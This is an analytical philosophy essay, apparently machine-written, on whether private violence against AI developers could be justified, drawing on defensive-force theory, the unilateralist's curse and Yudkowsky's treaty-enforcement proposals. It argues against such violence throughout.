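The standard view of necessity compares different ways of saving the same victim from the same threat, but some philosophers think it should compare more than this. Suppose a rescuer has time to save Alice by killing her attacker or to save Vicky by scaring hers away with a loud noise, but not both. Killing is necessary to save Alice but not to save a life, which gives the rescuer a reason to help Vicky instead. On this wider view, a person who wants to show that attacking an AI company is necessary has to compare the attack with everything else he could do to reduce the danger from AI, including research, campaigning and politics, and not just with peaceful ways of stopping that company.

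### A reasonable chance of success

An act that cannot avert a threat cannot be necessary for averting it. Suppose a woman has been poisoning a man for weeks and he has already swallowed a lethal dose. Killing her would not save him. McMahan thinks she is not liable to be killed in his defence, because a person is liable only to harm that is necessary. Frowe rejects that rule but agrees about this case, because she thinks the harm must at least be a means of averting the threat. Others think the poisoner is still liable and that killing her would be wrong for a different reason.

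If McMahan or Frowe is right, whether AI developers are liable to attack depends partly on whether attacking them would reduce the danger. Even a developer who was knowingly endangering everyone would keep his right not to be harmed by an attack that did not reduce it. The available evidence, which concerns how easily other people and companies take over the work, suggests that private attacks would not reduce the danger. Such attacks would therefore fail the necessity requirement even if the developers were liable, and they could not be justified as the lesser evil, because they would not prevent the greater one.

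Requiring a chance of success raises a well-known difficulty. A man surrounded by killers might be able to shoot one or two of them before he dies, with no hope of saving himself. Most people think he is allowed to, and the philosopher Daniel Statman argues that a theory that requires him to submit must be wrong. Statman's solution is that the man can still defend his honour by fighting back. Others see his resistance as a fitting protest.

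An attack on an AI company differs from the surrounded man's case, even if the attacker believes humanity is doomed. The surrounded man is shooting at people who are trying to murder him and have shown contempt for his life. AI developers aren't trying to murder anyone, and they usually expect to live or die along with everyone else. The surrounded man also has nothing left to lose, but on almost any estimate people who fear AI still have some chance of surviving, and a futile attack could reduce it.

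### Authority and last resort

Philosophers who write about war and rebellion usually add two conditions. Force must be a last resort, and somebody with the authority to act for the people concerned must decide to use it. A passer-by needs no permission to stop a man beating a child, but political violence needs authorization because it tries to settle a dispute for a whole society, and other people suffer the reprisals and loss of order that may follow.

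The requirements to use political channels and to try peaceful methods first both have limits. In *On anti-abortion violence*, Williams (2022) objects to the principle that people may never use illegal force while political channels remain formally open, because it would forbid a permanently oppressed minority from defending itself against extermination as long as its members could still vote. He adds that necessity does not require people to keep trying peaceful methods that are bound to fail.

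Williams is right that a vote can be worthless, but people who fear superintelligence aren't in that position. They can publish their arguments, sue, stand for office and persuade other voters, and everyone they need to persuade would also die in the catastrophe they fear. They haven't won yet, but that isn't evidence that they are excluded. Citizens of countries without advanced AI companies have a better complaint, because they bear the risk and can't vote for the governments that could stop it. Their own governments can still negotiate for them, though, and a private attacker has no better claim to represent them than those governments do.

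### Tyrants, slavery and genocide

Few people believe that political violence is always wrong. Cicero praised the assassination of Julius Caesar, and Germans now honour the officers who tried to kill Hitler in July 1944. Hardly anyone condemns the enslaved people who rebelled in Haiti or the Jews who fought in the Warsaw Ghetto in 1943. Defenders of violence against AI development cite such cases to show that the rule against political violence has exceptions, and ask why preventing human extinction should not be one.

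The clearest difference is that slavery and genocide were already happening, so the rebels did not have to rely on a forecast or weigh conflicting expert opinions. Those who fought were also often the victims, and they had no legal alternative. An enslaved person in Haiti could not vote, and the Jews in the ghetto could hardly appeal to a court. Someone who used force to stop AI development would be defending people who have ordinary political rights, most of whom have not asked for this kind of help.

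In some of these cases, violence could also achieve something without ending the whole evil. A person who escaped from slavery was free even while slavery continued elsewhere, and a prisoner who escaped from a death camp might survive the war. Nobody can escape from superintelligence in this way if it kills everyone. The argument for killing a tyrant depends on how much personal power he holds, since his death might end the policy, though often it doesn't. Caesar's assassins wanted to save the Roman Republic, but they brought about a civil war and then the rule of an emperor. No AI executive has anything like a dictator's personal power over whether the work continues.

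The accepted cases are also less morally clear-cut than people remember. John Brown raided Harpers Ferry in 1859 to start a slave uprising. The first person killed in the raid was Heyward Shepherd, a free Black man who worked for the railway. Someone who believes Brown was right about slavery can still blame him for Shepherd's death.

Readers of *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* offered two other exceptions, the English Parliament's war against Charles I and the American Revolution. The Crown considered both illegal. But one of those readers pointed out that Parliament and the Continental Congress claimed to be defending established rights that the Crown had violated. Both assemblies could also claim to speak for a public, however imperfectly. A lone attacker is accountable to nobody, so these examples support a requirement of authority more than they weaken it.

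### Abortion and animal farming

Opponents of abortion and of animal farming face a version of the same argument. Many of them believe that killing on a vast scale is happening now, and nearly all reject violence. *Killing Abortionists*, published by the anti-abortion group Stand to Reason, describes critics' accusation that opponents of abortion can't really believe it is murder, because they would have accepted the assassination of Nazi executioners but condemn the murder of abortion doctors. After one doctor had been murdered and another shot, Christianity Today (1993) wrote that most of the movement rejected such violence by instinct, but warned that instinct was not enough.

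Williams has made the most thorough attempt to show that if a fetus has the same moral status as a child, some violence against abortion would be justified. He imagines a country where lightly guarded camps kill hundreds or thousands of sedated young children every year and peaceful efforts to close them have failed. Very few people would deny that a resistance movement could justifiably use force there, and Williams argues that the same reasoning would apply to abortion. He finds that conclusion deeply unpalatable, so he treats it as an objection to the belief that a fetus has the same moral status as a child.

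There are several replies to this reasoning. In Verdict's *Why Pro-Life and Pro-Animal Violence Are Immoral* (2015), the legal scholar Sherry Colb argues that violence is unnecessary because the killing is so common. An activist who wants to save a fetus can give money to a pregnant woman who would continue her pregnancy if she could afford to, and one who wants to save an animal can adopt it from a farm sanctuary. When these options would save as many lives, an activist who chooses violence is acting on a preference and cannot claim that violence is necessary. A reader objected that the same reasoning would forbid attacking concentration camps, because there were so many of them. That is unfair to Colb, since people under Nazi rule had few peaceful ways to rescue anyone, but her argument depends on how many lives the peaceful options can save.

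In *How Not to Defend the Unborn*, Hershenov and Reed (2021) offer two other ways to oppose abortion without endorsing violence. One is to deny that it is always permissible to defend the innocent with violence. The other is to argue that abortion resembles refusing to keep someone alive with one's own body, and that it is wrong to kill people who kill to avoid giving life-saving aid. The second reply can't help people who fear AI, because AI developers are not being asked to keep anyone alive. The first would help, but they would need to explain when defending the innocent with violence is wrong.

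Other replies only restate the theory of defensive force. *Abortion and Killing in Defense of Others* (Bleeding Heart Libertarians, 2015) describes Batman confronting people who murder children and considers possible reasons for sparing them, for example that they mean well or that reasonable people disagree about whether killing six-year-olds is wrong. These reasons sound absurd in Batman's case. The post takes more seriously the objection that killing the murderers probably won't save anyone, but treats it as part of the necessity requirement.

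Philosophers call the corresponding argument about animals the militancy objection. If pigs and cows have a right not to be killed, it seems to follow that people may use force to defend them against farmers. Critics reject that implication and conclude that animals have no such right. *Animal Rights Pacifism* (2021) considers four replies and rejects three, including the claim that people who threaten animals are not liable to defensive force. Justice Everywhere's *If animals have rights, why not bomb slaughterhouses?* finds a purely pacifist reply unsatisfying, because someone who renounces violence allows much greater violence against animals to continue. In *In Defense of Direct Action*, Hardman (2021) goes further, arguing that coercion on behalf of animals is permissible unless something outweighs the case for it. Hardman, who wrote under a pseudonym, acknowledges that few philosophers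 directly support this view.

Whether a fetus or a pig has a right to life is a moral question, so a strong moral judgement that violence would be wrong can count as evidence about the answer. According to *Animal rights and self-defense theory*, McMahan has used this kind of reductio against the claim that fetuses have the full moral status of persons. Opponents of abortion have answers to it, but it is a better argument against the belief that abortion is murder than against the belief that AI is dangerous, because whether superintelligence would kill everyone is a factual question.

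Violence is also easier to defend in the parallel cases than in the case of AI, on the believers' own assumptions. Someone who thinks each abortion kills a child can count every abortion prevented as a life saved, whereas delaying one AI project may save nobody. If opponents of abortion can sincerely refuse violence, people who fear AI can do so more easily. Members of all three movements probably hold back partly from an instinct they have never fully explained. But people often recognise a sound moral limit before they can justify it, and the requirement of necessity explains much of this limit on violence.

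Williams argues that the failure of isolated attacks might show only that a larger campaign was necessary, not that violence is futile. He is right that futility depends on circumstances, but an effective campaign against AI development would have to keep succeeding in several powerful countries for years. That would amount to a war, and it would harm more innocent people than isolated attacks would. A group that could organise support on that scale would also have a much better chance of changing the law.

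### An absolute ban or a very strong one

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable*, says political violence and threats of it are wrong: "Period. Ever. No exceptions." He accepts the force a state needs to enforce its laws, but his rule, read literally, would still condemn the Warsaw Ghetto uprising. He was writing about attacks on AI executives in a functioning democracy, so he may not have meant it to apply to people resisting genocide.

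The alternative to an absolute ban is a strong ban that allows exceptions in principle. On this view, private political violence is wrong unless every condition of defensive force is clearly met, which almost never happens outside tyranny, slavery or mass murder. This fits most people's judgements about history better than an absolute ban does. Its weakness, which an absolute ban avoids, is that anyone desperate enough can convince himself that his case is the exception. There are good reasons to distrust that conclusion even when the reasoning seems sound.

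A strong ban on violence that can be overridden in extreme cases seems more accurate as moral theory, though an absolute ban may be the better rule for a campaign group to teach. The two differ about an imaginary case in which one attack would certainly save everyone and nothing else could. An absolute ban would still forbid that attack, while many philosophers would allow it, perhaps as the lesser evil. Both bans condemn actual private attacks on AI developers, because no attacker has had such certainty or power.

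### "Strategic, not moral"

Critics often say that AI safety advocates oppose violence only because it wouldn't work. One post that Mowshowitz collected claimed that Yudkowsky's support for force by states left him no reason to reject smaller acts of violence except that they are ineffective. On this view, his objection is strategic rather than moral and would disappear if violence became useful.

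The post overlooks the condition of authority. Someone can support a treaty that governments enforce and oppose private attacks on moral grounds, just as one can support prisons and oppose kidnapping. Mowshowitz also objects that critics keep asking for more. They expect people who call violence useless to add that it is immoral, and people who say both to add that they would condemn it even if it worked. He compares these critics to a person who asks whether their partner would still love them as a worm, and then resents having had to ask.

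Yudkowsky could say that people who fear extinction may simply be good people with morals, but he expects some readers to find that unconvincing. So he prefers to argue from effectiveness, which doesn't require readers to trust anyone's character: "there is one analysis that answers for all: It would not work." His choice of this argument doesn't show that he has no others.

The theory of defensive force shows that effectiveness is a moral matter, so the objection that violence would not work is not merely strategic. Hurting someone when it will not avert the threat is wrong because it hurts him for nothing. A surgeon who refuses to perform a dangerous operation because it can't help the patient is likewise acting on a moral reason. An advocate who objects only that violence would embarrass the movement or put off donors is giving a strategic reason, since it does not concern the victim.

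The critics are right that ineffectiveness can't be the only objection to violence, since a potential attacker already thinks violence works. Advocates who want to dissuade him also need to tell him that the person he wants to hurt has rights, that the people around that person have done nothing to lose theirs, and that nobody has authorised him to decide for everyone else.

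## Why a private judgement that violence is justified should be distrusted

If a ban on violence allows rare exceptions, somebody has to decide which cases qualify. A lone attacker decides for himself, usually in secret. He should distrust his conclusion for several reasons, even if he can't find a mistake in it. These reasons apply even to a consequentialist, someone who judges acts only by their results.

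### Rules for unreliable minds

*Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)* (Yudkowsky, 2008) describes a revolutionary who sincerely believes that he is better than the corrupt rulers. He takes power intending to benefit everyone, but ends up using it for himself as they did. Yudkowsky thinks evolution produced this pattern, because ancestors who believed in their own virtue and then profited from power left more descendants, who inherited both tendencies. He calls this running on "corrupted hardware".

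If Yudkowsky is right, seizing power can seem righteous without that being good evidence that it would do any good. Thinking harder may not help, because the same brain does the checking. He therefore recommends fixed rules against the acts people most often talk themselves into, such as "do not murder even for the good of the tribe". He deliberately words the rule to cover murders that really would benefit the tribe. A rule against murders that only seem to benefit it would stop nobody, since anyone tempted to break it would answer that in his case the benefit was real.

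Yudkowsky argues that humans should follow the rule against killing because judging each case separately leads them to worse results. He calls this "consequentialist reasoning at one meta-level up". Philosophers sometimes ask whether you should push one innocent person in front of a train to save five others, given that you know it will work. Yudkowsky considers it a dodge to reply that no human can know this, because life does sometimes force such choices on people. He does not think the rule is a basic moral truth, and he would let a well-designed AI without our tendency to corruption sacrifice one person to save five.

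The evolutionary explanation is speculative, and it fits imperfectly because someone who attacks an AI company can expect to go to prison, not to gain power as a successful revolutionary does. But people also deceive themselves for other rewards, such as feeling less helpless or being the one who saved everybody. The rule doesn't depend on evolution, only on a poor record among people who persuaded themselves that killing would do good. Yudkowsky appeals to such a record but gives no figures.

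His essay claims only that feeling righteous is weak evidence. The stronger claim, that concluding in favour of violence is itself a sign of error, follows if justified cases are rare. Suppose 10,000 people each wonder whether their cause justifies an attack, and it does for only one of them. Suppose also that they reason well, so that this one person gets the right answer and only 1% of the others get the wrong one. About 100 people will wrongly conclude that violence is justified, and one will be right. Anyone who reaches that conclusion therefore has about a 1% chance of being correct, however good the argument looks to him. For the same reason, most positive results from an accurate test for a rare disease are false. These numbers are invented, and somebody who thinks justified cases are common won't accept them. But feeling certain doesn't solve the problem, because the hundred people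 who are wrong may feel certain too.

### Social guardrails

G. K. Chesterton advised reformers not to remove a fence until they knew why somebody had put it there. Stricter advice applies to guardrails, the rules against serious harm that most people keep without working out the reasons each time. People should respect a guardrail even when they think they know its purpose, because it may have others. Someone who learned as a child that God forbids killing might lose his faith and decide that the rule has no basis. But the rule also lets strangers live together without arming themselves, whether or not God exists.

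If an attacker may use violence because he is convinced that enough lives depend on it, so may anyone else with that conviction, including the AI enthusiasts who regard delay as murder. He can't predict who would use this exception next, or against whom. Attackers tend to overlook this because they imagine that they will break the rule against violence once and everyone else will go on keeping it.

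Critics of the guardrail argument reply that it would have blocked every moral reform. In the 1950s, they say, it would have supported keeping the laws against homosexuality. They add that many supposedly ancient traditions are only two or three generations old. These are good reasons not to defend every custom this way. The case for the rule against private killing is much stronger, since the rule is very old, nearly every society has it, and we can see what happens where police and courts collapse. Killing also cannot be undone, unlike a legal reform that turns out badly.

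### The unilateralist's curse

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that when any one member of a group can do something that affects everybody, and each decides alone, the group can do too many harmful things even if none of its members is selfish or biased. In one example, scientists accidentally create an airborne form of HIV. Most of them think that publishing the discovery is too dangerous, but one disagrees and mentions it at a conference, so the discovery gets out despite the others' caution.

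In their model, an act has a true value that is the same whoever does it. Each of *N* people estimates that value with a random error, which is as likely to make the estimate too high as too low, and acts if the estimate is above zero. Suppose the act is in fact harmful, and let *p* be the probability that any one person wrongly thinks it good. Each person then judges correctly with probability 1 − *p*. If the errors are independent, everyone judges correctly with probability (1 − *p*)^*N*, so the probability that at least one person acts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

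If 20 people each have an independent 5% chance of wrongly thinking a harmful act good, the chance that at least one of them acts is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. With 100 people it is over 99%. Even if each person's chance of making the mistake were only one in 1,000, a group of 1,000 would have a 63% chance of producing an attacker.

This problem resembles the winner's curse in auctions. The bidders' average estimate of an item's value may be accurate, but the highest bidder wins, and he has probably overestimated it. Similarly, most people in a movement may judge violence correctly while the most mistaken member decides whether it happens. Adding members tends to make the average judgement more reliable, but it also makes the most extreme judgement worse.

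The 64% figure holds only if the 20 people make errors independently, but people who read the same essays often make the same mistakes. If all 20 were always right or wrong together, the chance of an attack would fall to 5%, but all 20 would attack when they were wrong. The model also assumes that everyone wants what is best for everyone. A real movement may include people with grudges, who make an attack more likely than the formula predicts.

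AI companies could be subject to the same curse. If several of them can build superintelligence and each decides alone, the one that most underestimates the danger will probably build it. Someone who took this as a reason to stop them by force would also be acting alone, on an unusually favourable estimate of what violence would achieve. Bostrom and his co-authors extend the curse to people who block others' actions, as when one country vetoes a United Nations resolution. The curse is therefore a reason for both the company and the attacker to accept a collective decision, and it doesn't give either of them a right to overrule everyone else.

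### Deferring to the group

The paper's remedy is a "principle of conformity", under which people in this position should become less willing to act alone, by enough to cancel the bias. The simplest way to do this is to share evidence and reasoning before anyone acts. Someone planning an attack can hardly do that, because seriously planning it with others is a crime, so he loses the criticism that might have corrected his judgement.

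A potential attacker could instead adjust his own estimate. A careful bidder asks what an item is probably worth if his bid is the highest. The attacker should likewise ask what an attack is probably worth if everyone else who could carry it out has decided against it. In one version of the model, where the true values of acts vary as much as people's errors do, each of two people should act only if his estimate is at least 0.54 standard deviations above zero. With four people, the threshold rises to one standard deviation. Bostrom and colleagues admit that few people could do this calculation in practice.

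Their third suggestion is to let the group decide what to do, whatever one privately believes, or to "comply in action, defy in thought". People can follow existing laws and customs, hold a vote, or, if no vote is possible, act only when they expect that a majority would approve. For example, in 1974 a large group of American microbiologists stopped research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, until they could discuss the risks together. The pause lasted until a conference at Asilomar agreed on guidelines in February 1975.

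The paper leaves open whether only the people able to act should have a vote, or everyone the act would affect. The answer hardly matters for violence against AI developers, because the law forbids it, most of the people it is supposed to save would refuse it, and nearly all informed people who share the fear of extinction reject it. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky wrote that the movement's leaders were all "begging their people to not be violent". Liron Shapira, who hosts debates about AI and shares the fear, answered "Absolutely not" when he asked himself whether people like him were calling for lawless violence. Someone who follows the slogan can still think the people who reject violence are all wrong and try to persuade them.

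This consensus may be weaker than it looks. Anyone who favoured violence would have legal reasons to keep quiet, and followers often copy their leaders, so their opinions aren't independent. One commenter on *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an essay critical of the paper, cites the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock's lesson that agreement should raise our confidence most when it comes from people whose views don't usually match. This strengthens the consensus, because the people who reject violence disagree about how likely extinction is, how soon it might come and whether acts should be judged only by their results.

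Yudkowsky also cites the taunts about cowardice and insincerity as evidence, inferring that the people who post them expect violence to help their own side. This evidence is weaker, since people often post insults without thinking about the consequences.

### Moral uncertainty and very large stakes

An attacker may also be wrong about which moral view is correct. Suppose someone is 80% confident that only results matter and 20% confident that killing an innocent person is wrong whatever the results. He would be reckless to ignore a one in five chance that he is about to commit an unjustifiable murder. If the attack would probably achieve nothing, it is wrong on both views. Bostrom and his co-authors point out that deferring to the group also makes sense on many moral views. Someone who judges rules by the results of everyone accepting them can treat deference as a moral principle, while others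 can treat it as a practical guide.

Moral uncertainty gives less protection against justifying violence when the stakes are enormous. If a person weights the stakes under each moral view by his confidence in that view, eight billion lives may outweigh even a large chance that killing is always wrong. Counting future people makes the numbers far bigger. Longtermism is the view that improving the very distant future is one of the most important things we can do. Two of its leading advocates, Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, calculate that if 10^14 people will live in the future, cutting the risk of extinction by one millionth of one percentage point is worth as much as saving a million lives.

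The philosopher Émile Torres quotes this calculation in Current Affairs' *The Dangerous Ideas of "Longtermism" and "Existential Risk"* (2021) and fears that such reasoning could excuse atrocities. If almost any reduction in risk is worth a million lives, it is hard to say what someone who accepts the calculation should refuse to do. Torres also cites the Swedish scholar Olle Häggström, who worried about what political leaders might do if they took such calculations seriously.

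Peter Singer's warning carries extra weight because, as a utilitarian, he has no objection to counting lives. In *The Hinge of History* (2021), he recalls that Lenin and Stalin used Marx's vision of communism as the goal of history to justify their crimes, and that the Nazis murdered and enslaved people for the sake of a "Thousand-Year Reich". He doesn't suggest that anyone now worried about extinction would tolerate atrocities, but points out that Marx never expected a regime to terrorise people in his name. Singer advises reducing the risk of extinction in ways that also benefit people living now or in the near future.

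An article in Tech Policy Press makes a similar comparison with the Islamic State, whose followers believed that ordinary moral rules no longer applied in the last days. The parallel is loose, because the Islamic State used its vision of the end to rally followers, while people who fear AI want to prevent the end. But both might believe that an emergency suspends the usual rules.

Readers of Singer's article defended longtermism. One imagined warning the young Singer that his concern for billions of farmed animals could be used to justify genocide, and guessed that he would not have given up that concern. Any moral view that ranks some problems above others can be abused like this. Another reader said we should be careful how we present a belief that is dangerous but not false, rather than reject it. A third suggested combining concern for the future with an absolute rule against committing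 atrocities, even to prevent worse ones. Torres acknowledges that some longtermists have proposed such limits. Nick Bostrom, whom Torres criticises most, is also the first author of the paper on the unilateralist's curse.

These replies work as a defence of longtermism, and people can fear extinction without being longtermists, since it would kill everyone alive today. But the replies don't remove the danger that an individual will reason his way to an atrocity. A rule against atrocities protects other people only if he keeps it even when his calculations favour breaking it, and the larger the numbers in those calculations, the more tempted he will be.

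### Would this have condemned justified resisters?

The main objection is that this much distrust would have stopped people we now admire. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* names four: Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 decided that a warning of American missiles was a false alarm; Oskar Schindler, who saved Jewish workers from the Nazis; Ignaz Semmelweis, who urged doctors to wash their hands; and Harriet Tubman, who led people out of slavery. The essay argues that punishment, group loyalty and the difficulty of improving anything already hold people back, so more deference would mostly slow progress.

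The paper concedes much of this. It cites Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although most of the colleagues who could have done the same presumably thought it wrong. The paper admits that conformity might not have improved history overall, but suggests that we may remember dissenters who were right more readily than those who did harm. It also suggests that Ellsberg might have won a vote that included outsiders. A commenter on the critical essay adds that many of Ellsberg's colleagues had taken part in what the leak exposed, so their disapproval was poor evidence about the common good.

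Most of these people disobeyed without attacking anyone, and others could check whether they were right. Newspaper readers could examine Ellsberg's documents, and he stood trial for the leak. Doctors could count how many patients died with and without handwashing. The wrongs that Tubman and Schindler resisted were already happening, as in the other cases of slavery and genocide. The slaveholders who disagreed with Tubman profited from slavery, and the people she led to freedom wanted her help.

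Petrov is a harder case. He had only a few minutes to decide, relied on his own judgement, and acted without the public's knowledge. But he used that judgement to avoid starting a war. We should distrust private judgement most when someone uses it to justify hurting people, because mistakes then do the most harm and are hardest to put right.

Someone who attacks an AI developer has only a disputed forecast to go on, and others who share that forecast reject his method. Some of them work for AI companies and may be biased. But those who campaign for a ban, unlike Ellsberg's colleagues, have nothing to hide, and they expect to die with everyone else if they fail. The attacker answers to nobody until a court tries him, after he has already harmed his victim.

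His belief that lawful methods have failed needs the same scrutiny. The Combating Terrorism Center at West Point describes a pattern in which people see a technology as harmful, think institutions are closed to their complaints, and turn against those who visibly develop or use it. Even when the technology is harmful, they may be wrong that institutions are closed to them.

The comparison with past resisters would be closer if an AI system were already killing people and its owners refused to switch it off. But everyone, including the police and the army, could then see the evidence, and a private attacker would have less reason to act alone.

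## The position that only lawful state force can be justified

Eliezer Yudkowsky condemns private attacks on AI companies, but he wants governments to ban superintelligence everywhere and to use military force against any country that defies the ban. Critics doubt that these views are consistent.

### The TIME article

In March 2023 an open letter asked AI companies to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, for at least six months. Yudkowsky did not sign it because he thought it asked for too little. In an article for TIME on 29 March, he called for an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armed forces. Under his proposal, countries would shut down the largest clusters of AI chips, track every chip sold and cap the computing power anyone could use to train a system, lowering the cap as training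 methods improved.

Yudkowsky's passage on enforcement became notorious. He wrote that if intelligence agencies found a country outside the agreement building a cluster, other countries should fear war less than a breach of the ban and "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He also wanted diplomats to say openly that preventing extinction mattered more than preventing a full nuclear exchange, and that nuclear-armed allies would accept some risk of such an exchange to stop large training runs.

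This ranking follows from his belief that superintelligence built anywhere, under anything like present conditions, would kill everyone. A nuclear war would probably leave survivors. But the argument is much weaker for someone less certain of extinction. If a strike would cut the risk of extinction by one percentage point but carry a 20% risk of nuclear war, a person could think extinction far worse than nuclear war and still oppose the strike.

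Yudkowsky published two clarifications within days. In the first, he said he had mentioned force because every law depends on it, and because George Orwell had taught him that euphemisms help brutal policies win support. He argued that sanctions can starve families and treaties can lead to wars, so people who propose them should admit the harm they can do. In the second, he denied proposing nuclear strikes and said the attack would use conventional weapons. The nuclear risk he had in mind was retaliation by the country attacked. He supports the taboo against using nuclear weapons first.

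In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky imagines that North Korea, which may have about 50 nuclear bombs, steals chips and builds an unmonitored data centre. He argues that the United States and China should say they are terrified and will destroy the data centre unless North Korea shuts it down. He doubts that North Korea would answer a conventional strike with nuclear weapons, but he would support the strike despite that risk.

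He thinks such warnings must be blunt because vague ones have led to wars. He cites an account that Hitler invaded Poland partly because he read Britain's polite diplomatic messages himself and took them as a sign of weakness. A commenter replied that Hitler did consult his foreign minister, Joachim von Ribbentrop, who persuaded him that the British were bluffing. If so, blunt warnings may not be enough, because a government can understand a threat and still not believe it.

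### The disputed quotations

Yudkowsky accuses opponents of lying when they attribute the phrases "bombing datacenters" and "nuking datacenters" to him. The first phrase omits that he was writing about governments enforcing an international ban after diplomacy had failed, so it could equally describe a lone attacker. He also asked states to be *willing* to strike, and hoped they would never need to.

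Futurism quoted the airstrike sentence accurately, but also said he wanted "hell to pay" for violations, which suggests revenge more than prevention. Vice's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* objected that he was asking people to fear a hypothetical danger more than the nuclear war his proposal might cause. The headline is blunt, but it's closer to his position than the invented quotations, because he did rank preventing extinction above preventing nuclear war.

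His 2026 essay leaves out some of the history behind the phrase about "nuking". In a podcast recorded before the TIME article, he tried to picture a world that had survived, and asked how it could have reached the point where the United States and China had agreed to use nuclear weapons against Russia if Russia built too large a cluster. When people later drew attention to the remark, he withdrew it and apologised, explaining that he had been speaking off the cuff and did not endorse such a policy. So the quotation is false, but critics who remember him talking about nuclear enforcement are recalling a real remark.

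### What makes lawful force different

Yudkowsky opens his 2026 essay with the humorist P. J. O'Rourke's observation that all taxes depend on a gun to somebody's head. Someone who refuses to pay gets a fine, then prison, and may be shot while trying to escape. Yudkowsky accepts this but denies that it makes the state the same as a bandit. He argues that in a well-run country, the state's force is predictable and avoidable, so taxpayers know that nobody will shoot them if they pay. That force also comes from only a few sources, such as the nation and the city, whose rules people can learn.

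Lawful force can be predictable even when it is unjust. A ruler who takes two thirds of a peasant's harvest wrongs him, but the peasant knows that handing over the grain will keep the soldiers away. An AI engineer can't avoid private violence in the same way, because he can't learn the rules of every stranger with a grievance or know which job or public remark might make him a target. Yudkowsky wants Sam Altman to fear force only from his country, state, county and city, as he did before, with one new law that forbids everyone, including Altman, to build superintelligence.

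He also thinks the reach of a danger should determine who makes the rules. If a product endangers only customers who know the risk, they and the company can decide for themselves. If it harms people nearby, as cigarette smoke does, a city or country can regulate it. Superintelligence could kill people on the other side of the planet, so he considers it a matter for treaties. MIRI researchers have drafted one. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, describes it as halting dangerous advances while preserving access to safe existing applications.

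Predictability matters morally because it gives people a chance to comply. A law against drunk driving does most of its good when people leave their cars at home, and nobody gets hurt. A ban on superintelligence would likewise tell developers in advance what to stop doing and punish only those who continued. One reader of Yudkowsky's essay compared such a ban to *Minority Report*, in which the police arrest people for crimes they have not yet committed. The comparison fits a private attacker better, since he punishes people for work that was legal when they did it.

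Predictability alone does not make force legitimate. A gang that charges every shopkeeper a fixed fee for "protection" is a known source of force, and shopkeepers can avoid a beating by paying. But it lacks authority, including any duty to answer to the people it threatens. Yudkowsky's three features explain why people find a state easier to live under than a crowd of vigilantes, but a full defence of state force also needs courts, elections or some other way to hold officials responsible.

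### If airstrikes, why not smaller attacks?

Critics argue that someone who would risk a nuclear war to prevent extinction has no principled objection to a firebomb, which would kill far fewer people. Yudkowsky cannot easily reply that the airstrike might never happen, because he said in his first clarification that threatening force is not very different morally from using it.

Yudkowsky's answer is that law makes a difference in itself. He gave the example of a city councillor who enforces restrictive planning rules. He thinks such rules are wrong and ultimately rest on force, but he argues that someone who shot the councillor would harm society, and would be misusing language if he claimed that the councillor had been violent first. In April 2026, somebody fired at the home of an Indianapolis councillor who had supported a data centre.

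Yudkowsky is right that the critics' inference fails, because they compare only the amount of harm. Few people think a small act of violence is permissible whenever a larger one would be. A citizen can support a war he expects to kill thousands and still deny that his neighbour may shoot one enemy sympathiser. The government can negotiate, accept a surrender and answer to voters, while the neighbour has appointed himself. An isolated attack is also less likely to succeed than the airstrike Yudkowsky supports, because it would leave other developers free to continue, whereas the airstrike would protect a ban that had stopped the work elsewhere.

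The critics are right, more narrowly, that Yudkowsky can't object to private violence on the ground that killing innocent people is always wrong, because an airstrike could kill cleaners and technicians who pose no threat to anyone. His moral objection has to rest on who has the authority to use force, on the harm that private violence does to a society, and on his claim that it would not work. That is still a moral position, but it is less simple than an absolute rule against killing, and people who hear only about the airstrikes may miss it.

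### Would the airstrike be lawful?

The proposed airstrike is easiest to call "lawful" if the target country has signed the treaty and agreed to this method of enforcement. But Yudkowsky also wants to strike countries that never signed. A commenter on a copy of his article *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* objected that this goes considerably beyond a treaty "with teeth". Yudkowsky concedes that most treaties bind only the countries that sign them and that such a strike would be extraordinary. He thinks it is necessary because no plan could work if it depended on every country joining voluntarily.

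His precedent is Israel's 1981 airstrike on Osirak, an unfinished nuclear reactor in Iraq. He argues that without the strike, Iraq might have had nuclear weapons when it invaded Kuwait in 1990. The strike is stronger evidence that states carry out such attacks than that they are permitted to. The United Nations Security Council unanimously condemned it as a violation of the UN Charter, and historians still disagree about whether it delayed Iraq's weapons programme or led Iraq to continue the programme in secret.

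The UN Charter forbids states from using force against one another except in self-defence or with the Security Council's authorisation. Some governments claim a right to strike first when an attack is imminent, but a half-built data centre is hard to describe as an imminent attack, even for someone who expects it to lead to one. The Security Council could authorise enforcement against North Korea, but not against Russia, the holdout in Yudkowsky's clarification, because Russia has a veto.

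The force would also be less avoidable than his description suggests. A government could avoid the strike by shutting down its data centre, but the people working there or living nearby might have no say in that decision, especially in a dictatorship. This is true of most wars and doesn't rule out a justification for the strike. But it makes the contrast between lawful force and violence less clear in the international case that made Yudkowsky's proposal famous than inside a well-governed country.

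A coalition of states would have advantages over a private attacker. It could announce its rule years in advance, inspect the site, try sanctions and offer the other country something in return for complying. Other governments could challenge its evidence. If it acted without legal authority, it would have to justify its use of force as an exception to international law, and these steps would be a large part of its case.

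### Lawless states and laws that fail to act

Some readers of *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* agreed that predictable punishment is better than vigilantism but denied that states always punish predictably and that private groups are always vigilantes. One commenter with experience of Russia said the authorities there design laws so that everyone breaks them. An offence such as fraud can be broad enough to cover almost any business, which lets officials choose whom to prosecute. The commenter gave the opposition leader Alexei Navalny as an example. People in such a country cannot avoid the state's force by trying to obey the law.

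Yudkowsky limited his claim to a "high-functioning ideal state" and said that it did not describe every actual country. The Russian example doesn't refute him, but it shows that the legality of force is weak evidence that the force is justified. It also raises a problem for a global ban on superintelligence, which would have to rely on some governments that use law to frighten their own citizens. Those governments might enforce the ban effectively and use the same powers against critics.

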